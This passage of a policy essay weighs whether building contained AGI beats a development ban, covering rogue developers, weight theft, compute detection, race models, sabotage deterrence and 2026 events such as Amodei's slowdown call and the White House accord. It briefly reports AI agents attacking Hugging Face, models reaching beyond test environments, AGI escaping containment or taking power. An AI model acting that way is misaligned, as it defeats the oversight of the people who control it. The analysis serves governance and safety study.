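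This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but expect that otherwise even consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary people's machines, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Miotti gives a similar warning about terrorists and other small groups. Rogue developers are therefore a much bigger problem for a ban that leaves research alone than for one that slows it.

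Research is harder to police than chips because people can keep ideas in their heads. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and would have inspectors check that permitted training runs use no unfamiliar methods. A researcher working alone could still discover a new method, but testing whether it works on large models takes chips, so the restrictions on research and chips support each other.

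### Stealing or downloading a model

A rogue developer could avoid most of this expense by starting with somebody else's model. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model and train it further without repeating the original training.

Companies already let people download the weights of many capable models, and a ban on training would not remove these copies. None of these models is AGI, so a group evading the ban would still have to develop the missing abilities, but it could use its chips for that instead of for training basic skills.

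Stolen AGI would be much worse. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the whole model. A group with 16 H100s, too few to train anything impressive, could run a copy, though perhaps slowly and only a few tasks at a time. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) concludes that protecting weights from theft by foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security. Most rogue developers are less capable than a foreign intelligence agency, but they could buy weights stolen by an agency or a dishonest employee.

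Building a contained AGI creates a file that a rogue developer can steal, a risk that waiting avoids. The easiest route to rogue AGI is to steal it from a careful project, so containment has to prevent theft as well as escape.

### Finding a hidden project

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors have to stop people from using monitored chips to break the rules, track new chips, and find existing chips that are hidden. The two authors expect the first two tasks to remain feasible even if dangerous AI comes to need much less computing. If monitoring left any doubt, inspectors could cut a building's power. New chips are easy to track because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and three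 firms produce the special memory these chips need.

Finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become impractical as data centres get smaller. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips, mainly because of their cooling equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above that size worldwide, so inspectors could visit all of them. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, so inspectors would have far more buildings to check.

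Public records of where AI chips are located are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million had Chinese owners, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unidentified owners. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would be only 0.05% of the total. Governments could do better than a research group because they can demand sales records and search buildings, but they would first have to find the chips that people bought before there was a register.

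*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests questioning the suppliers of data-centre equipment and checking declared sites for hidden rooms. Electricity companies can look for unexplained demand. A secret site could avoid drawing on the grid by using a naval reactor, but few rogue developers have one. Underwater data centres might escape many of these methods. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether they could be made large enough to train leading models, or seriously studied how easy they would be to detect.

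The weakest part of a secret project may be its people, since any of them could report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that spreading chips across many small sites would probably require many accomplices. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, which considers whether an AI company could hide a breakthrough, notes that leaks become more likely as more people know about it. If each member of a hidden project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it each year, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 40% with 50 members and more than 99% with 500. As training gets cheaper and AI takes over more of the work, projects will need fewer people, so this safeguard will weaken too.

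Detection does not have to be perfect to discourage people. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a principle from cryptography: a cheat who needs to stay hidden will hold back if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

If cheating would bring $1 billion and being caught would cost $5 billion, inspectors need to catch slightly more than one cheat in five to deter cheating. Such penalties work on companies and investors, who have a lot to lose, but work badly on fanatics or anybody who thinks AGI would put them beyond punishment.

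*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That would be soon enough to stop most rogue developers, as long as building AGI still took enough computing power for inspectors to detect.

### Whether one evader makes prevention futile

Some critics accept all this but still think a ban is pointless, because they expect somebody to evade it eventually and believe one uncontained AGI is enough for a catastrophe. Both claims may be true, but a ban could still change the risk by affecting how many people try to build AGI, how likely each is to succeed and how long success takes.

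Suppose that without a ban there is a 30% chance each year that somebody builds AGI outside containment. The chance that it happens within ten years is then about 97%. If a ban cuts the yearly chance to 2%, the ten-year chance falls to 18%, and the average wait rises from just over three years to 50. If the ban lasted forever, an evader would still eventually succeed, but people would have had decades to solve alignment, improve inspections or build defences. Yudkowsky and Soares make the practical version of this reply in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*. They expect some countries to be reckless, and want monitoring and enforcement that make evasion difficult and costly.

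A better objection comes from Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, which argues that if governments outlaw superintelligence, only outlaws will develop it. A ban could stop the careful laboratories and leave development to people with weaker containment and worse intentions.

Whether this makes the ban harmful depends on how likely outlaws are to succeed. Suppose that without a ban, law-abiding companies would certainly build AGI within ten years, with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that AGI built by outlaws would have an 80% chance of causing one. The ban then lowers the risk over those ten years if outlaws have less than a 25% chance of building AGI. If their chance is 2% a year, it comes to 18% over the decade, and the total risk of catastrophe falls to about 15%. At 4% a year, they succeed about a third of the time, and the total risk rises to 27%. This comparison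 favours letting companies build AGI, since it assumes that no outlaw would build it without a ban and that the danger would end once a company had succeeded.

Outlaws become more likely to succeed as costs fall. If their chance of success is 1% in the first year and doubles every year, the total chance reaches 14% after four years and 28% after five. On the same assumptions, a ban that let research continue would be worth having for about four years. A ban that held the chance at 1% a year would still be worthwhile after 25 years, when the total would be about 22%. The argument from outlaws is therefore a strong reason to control chips and research together and to use the early years well. It is a reason to abandon prevention only if governments cannot slow the decline in costs.

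### AGI as a defence against rogue AGI

The last argument for building first is that people will need a good AGI to protect them from a bad one. Mindplex's essay argues that a benevolent superintelligence could watch for rogue AIs, neutralise them and enforce global standards. It compares this to nuclear deterrence and antivirus software.

Neither comparison fits well. Antivirus programs protect computers without being viruses, so they are a better precedent for specialised defences than for building AGI. Nuclear deterrence works on governments that fear retaliation, but a hidden group may have no territory to threaten, and an AI system that had copied itself to thousands of computers might be little affected by the loss of one.

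The argument also assumes that the defenders will finish before the rogue developer does, with enough time left to make their system safe and put it to work. Finishing first is plausible because they have far more chips. But an AGI that stays in containment cannot hunt for rogue AIs on the internet. The defenders could ask it for advice and act on that advice themselves, which might be too slow, or they could release it, which would give up the protection that made the project seem acceptable. The pressure to release it early would grow with the urgency of the threat.

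Even a prompt and loyal defender might not stop every attack. Scher and colleagues expect AI to help with some technologies for which attacking takes far fewer resources than defending, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage at first. Defenders might eventually secure every important computer network, for instance, but until then attackers need only one that is still vulnerable.

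People also have to trust that the system shares its makers' aims and that the makers will use it only for defence. Those who do not may start their own projects. Scher and colleagues warn that if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, as few as one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. A system able to find and disable every rogue AI could also be used against political opponents. Aguirre argues that AGI would eventually take power from its makers.

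The earlier model of displacement can be used to estimate how safe a defensive project would have to be. Suppose that rogue developers pose a 5% risk of catastrophe, and that a defensive AGI would remove 60% of it. Building the defender lowers the total risk only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe, before or after release, is below about 3.1%. If there is a 30% chance that the rogue system arrives before the defender is ready, the defender removes only 42% of the risk and the limit falls to 2.2%.

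Theft or copying could remove even this margin. If the project doubled the risk from rogue developers by letting them steal its model or copy its methods, that risk would rise from 5% to 10%. A defender that stopped 42% of it would leave 5.8%, which is more than the original 5%. The project would therefore make the world more dangerous even if its own system never did any harm.

People who do not build AGI still have ways to defend themselves. Under MIRI's draft, they could keep running existing models on millions of monitored chips and use them to fix software, search for suspicious purchases and look for signs of an attack. A hidden group with 10,000 chips would have less than a thousandth of the world's supply. Having more chips might not make up for a large difference in ability, so a defensive AGI would be most valuable against a rogue system already running that weaker AI could not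 stop. To justify building a defensive AGI in advance, its supporters have to show that such a rogue system is likely to appear despite a ban, and that they could finish theirs in time and keep it from being stolen.

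## State programmes and the argument that a rival will build it anyway

A government can close its own laboratories, but another government may then build AGI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that not building AI deprives people of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". As a case for building AGI first, the argument has four premises:

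1. A rival will build AGI soon.
2. The rival will be less careful than the country making the argument.
3. If that country builds AGI first, it will prevent or soften the harm from the rival's AGI.
4. Its project will not speed the rival up.

The first two premises describe the danger the country faces if it holds back, but they don't show that building would help. Whether building helps depends on the last two premises, which determine displacement, the fraction of the rival's risk that the country's own project removes.

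Suppose the project prevents a fraction *g* of the catastrophes the rival would cause, but also makes the rival hurry, which multiplies the remaining risk by *h*. Displacement is then

*f* = 1 − (1 − *g*)*h*.

Suppose a project prevents half of the catastrophes and the rival poses a 40% risk. If the project leaves the rival's pace unchanged, displacement is 0.5 and the project's own risk has to stay below 25%. If it raises the remaining risk by half, displacement falls to 0.25 and the limit falls to about 14%. If it doubles the remaining risk, displacement is zero and no level of risk is low enough. Displacement is negative whenever *g* is less than 1 − 1/*h*.

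Believing the first premise can also make it true. If two governments would both rather not build AGI, but each expects the other to, both may start projects, and each project then confirms the other side's fear. The Manhattan Project began partly because physicists feared a German atomic bomb. Germany never came close to building one, and the American project continued after this became clear. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason, but he was a rare exception.

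There are many possible rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The paper warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides for everyone. If ten governments each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that AGI is safe to build, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. This supports the first two premises, but it also means that a government confident in its own caution may be the one making the mistake.

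### How states differ from rogue developers

A state has far more money than a rogue developer. It can also classify its AGI work, punish people who leak it and keep foreign inspectors away. It can exempt itself from its own ban and order companies to hand over their chips and models.

A state also has military reasons to want AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that AGI might give its owners overwhelming military, economic or political power, including help with new weapons and plans for political takeovers. As early as 2000, the US Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010, and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. A side that is losing may also take risks it would otherwise avoid. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that a military developer might deploy its system in a desperate attempt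 to overthrow its competitors by force.

In other respects a state is easier to influence. It has territory, trade and citizens to lose, so sanctions and threats can work on it. It can also sign agreements and expect something in return.

Sotala and Yampolskiy add that restrictions may encourage a state to race. If careful countries stop, whoever continues can expect a bigger advantage from finishing first, and a country that cannot buy advanced chips has more reason to make its own. A ban that covers only some of the leading states could therefore raise the risk from the others. This is a reason to bring rivals into an agreement, and equally a reason not to try to outrun them, since a race gives them the same incentive.

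### Whether a state would keep its safeguards

People disagreed in the 2014 discussion of *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely* about how careful a state project would be. The essay argues that a large project could research safety alongside the main work, and that such a project would be harder for the first AGI to outdo because so many people and so much hardware would have gone into building the AGI.

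One commenter thought competition would leave no time for safety. The commenter pointed out that the US military was already developing robots for the infantry and that almost any step towards AGI would improve them, and concluded that this left little time "to play in sandboxes".

The essay's defender answered that military research projects usually receive extensive, if sometimes poor, testing. A government would also guard the details of its system closely to stop others from copying it, which is a safety measure. But the defender promised only precautions that "wouldn't slow things down tremendously", and accepted that urgency might rule out the best ones.

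This concession matters because money can pay for guards, isolated computers and extra staff, but some tests take months however many people work on them. A project that is a month ahead of its rival can spend only a month on such tests without losing first place. According to the essay, the political will for the project would come from competition with unfriendly countries, so the same rivalry that brings in money for safeguards would leave no time for the slower tests.

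### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this trade between safety and speed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AGI first. That team avoids disaster with probability *s*.

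A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. The second team's payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The second team does better by overtaking if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader cannot choose a higher safety than that without risking its lead. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing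 a disaster. If enmity fell to 0.4, it could choose a safety of 0.5.

Teams choose differently if they know less. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses *s* = μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*), with the same maximum. This table gives the resulting chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2, which means that the gap between the best and worst possible teams is worth twice what full safety costs:

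| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely, partly because the top two tend to be closer in capability. Lower enmity between teams (*e*) reduces the risk. With five fully informed teams, halving *e* cuts it from 67% to 45%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to promises by AI companies to share extreme profits, which could make losing the race less painful.

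A more surprising result is that, in this model, ignorance is always the safest condition. A team that does not know its position chooses a level of safety that suits an average one, but a team that learns it is only just ahead has to cut its precautions. Learning about rivals as well as oneself, however, does not always add to the danger.

The result could mislead governments, because the teams in the model choose once and cannot make agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. Secrecy may therefore reduce the danger if rivals will race regardless, but an agreement to slow down needs openness.

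In the simplified AI race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants also based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and a few simple rules of this kind reproduced most of the pattern in those choices. The experimenters concluded that people may take risks they fully understand because competition makes those risks worth taking. Convincing a rival government that AGI is dangerous may therefore not be enough to slow it down.

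For a country deciding whether to build, the model's clearest lesson is that joining a lone team can greatly increase the risk. A lone team has no competitor and chooses full safety. Adding a second team raises the risk to as much as 42% in the table, so the second team's displacement is strongly negative. However, every team in the model would be careful without competition. The model leaves out a rival who would be reckless even alone, and that kind of rival would do most to justify building first.

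### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AGI could threaten to sabotage it instead of building its own. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, developed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

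If one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. They could then escalate to overt cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already roughly in this position. They want governments to make the threat clearer and more stable, for instance by agreeing on the steps of escalation and placing large data centres away from cities. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rivals would notice it and might attack.

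Critics, including Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubt that states could monitor rivals' AI projects well enough to make the threat work. A state might miss a breakthrough that needed no new buildings, or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one. If 5 of 100 large AI projects were real bids for dominance, and spies identified 90% of them but also flagged 10% of the other projects, they would flag 4 or 5 real bids and 9 or 10 harmless projects. About two-thirds of attacks on flagged projects would then hit harmless ones.

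Sabotage may also only delay a project. If a project needs two years of work and a rival destroys six months of progress every nine months, it still finishes after four and a half years. It would never finish if the attacks came every six months, but attacks that frequent might start a war. In a 2025 commentary for the research organisation RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned whether such a system would be stable. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this plan requires one state to strike first because of what another might soon build.

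Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that imperfect deterrence is better than the alternatives. That is plausible if the alternative is an open race. An agreement with inspections would be better still, since it would give both sides better information than spies can and less reason to attack.

A contained state project could provoke as much sabotage as an uncontained one. A rival fears both an escaped AGI and an obedient one in its enemy's hands, and good containment makes the system more useful to its owner. A cyberattack might also damage the containment barriers as well as the training run.

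### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

Events in 2026 gave some evidence of how rivals behave. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts, which were viewed well over 100 million times. Four days after he resigned, Amodei called for a slower pace.

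His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can teach researchers a great deal, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles the 2014 argument for studying early AGIs, except that Amodei wants to slow development while the research takes place.

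Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

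Rival companies responded quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This suggests that a developer's speed can depend on what it expects others to do, so the first premise should not treat a rival's plans as fixed. However, a company can endorse a slower pace without slowing down. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, notes that the companies were still expanding their computing power and preparing new models.

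Amodei's proposed slowdown was less attractive to governments. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, he wanted any slowdown, at least in the near term, to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as hoping that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

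In the race model, a wider lead lets the leader spend more time on safety. But in the experiment, people who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and a country that is behind can still cause a catastrophe. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei did not fully support his claims about the danger of a Chinese lead.

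China's foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). President Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its advantage over China under a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). The Chinese experts Qi interviewed thought both sides of the American debate wanted to hold China back. These reactions show that both governments want to do well in AI and distrust each other, but not that either has a secret AGI programme or that China would be less careful than the United States.

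David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought their models were dangerous, they could slow down by themselves. A company that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety without being overtaken. After that, slowing down may mean losing its lead, which is why Amodei wants rivals to slow down too.

### The accord, the copied models and the United Nations

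On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and stop them from hacking other systems, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems.

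The accord had no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had since agreed to set up their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

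If all six companies keep these promises, paying for audits puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others, which removes one reason to cut corners. The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI, and it does not bind Chinese companies or a secret government programme. It therefore supports the conditional claim by improving containment at existing projects, but it does not change the race with China.

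A dispute about copying bears on the premise that one country's project will not speed up its rival's. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

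One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). If the official is right, each American advance has also helped China advance. A laboratory with a strictly contained AGI could prevent distillation by giving outsiders no access, but then it could not sell the system. News that AGI was possible might still persuade a rival to invest more.

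At the United Nations later that month, governments showed more interest in restraint. Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", but Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Amodei, Sam Altman and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

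Most of the 22 countries have no leading AI company to slow down, but the leading companies have customers there. Aguirre wants every country to bar companies from its market if they fail basic safety requirements. This would reduce what a company gains by building AGI first, but it would have little effect on a military programme that sells nothing.

The United States and China took a small step when the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Before the two presidents met, an analyst told Forlini that any agreement was "a long way" off because the countries had not settled basic matters such as which models to test and how. A hotline cannot slow a project down, but it might prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. It also suggests that neither government sees the other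 as impossible to deal with, so the claim that a rival will build AGI whatever anyone does is too strong.

### Whether careful companies should be at the frontier

Companies make a similar argument about one another. A safety-minded company may say that less careful ones will build AGI anyway, so it should stay among the leaders. In Amodei's version, which he calls a "race to the top", a careful company publishes its safety methods, attracts good staff and shows that responsible practices are compatible with success, which puts pressure on competitors to adopt them too. He says the phrase does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, so his version does not depend on finishing first.

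For example, when somebody joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

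Others think such companies make the race worse. Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October, urged safety-minded staff to quit. On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and said the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

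Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about enormous potential revenue. Its leaders may be sincere, but they would profit from concluding that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead.

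A company can make its competitors both more careful and faster, so both sides can be partly right. Amodei accepts that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over safety but "also accelerates the field". To justify its place, the company has to reduce the danger from other companies by more than the danger it adds through its own systems and by speeding up the field.

Evidence for the benefit is mixed. Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators in September, and the White House accord recommended independent auditors or evaluators later that month. Anthropic's example may have helped, but the accord also followed incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in which models reached beyond their test environments, so the companies had another reason to act. Nobody can observe how the other companies would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed.

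The evidence about speed is clearer. METR's measurements suggest that Anthropic's models are speeding up the development of their successors, and competitors have to keep up. If Anthropic stopped, other companies would probably continue, but they would have one fewer leading developer to keep up with. Anthropic's February decision also suggests that competition can weaken the commitments of a developer that takes safety seriously.

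The same reasoning applies to the people Bengio addressed. A safety researcher who stays may prevent an accident, and leaving could hand the work to someone less careful. But an engineer who mainly makes models more capable cannot justify staying merely because somebody else would take the job. The engineer also needs a reason to think the replacement would do more harm.
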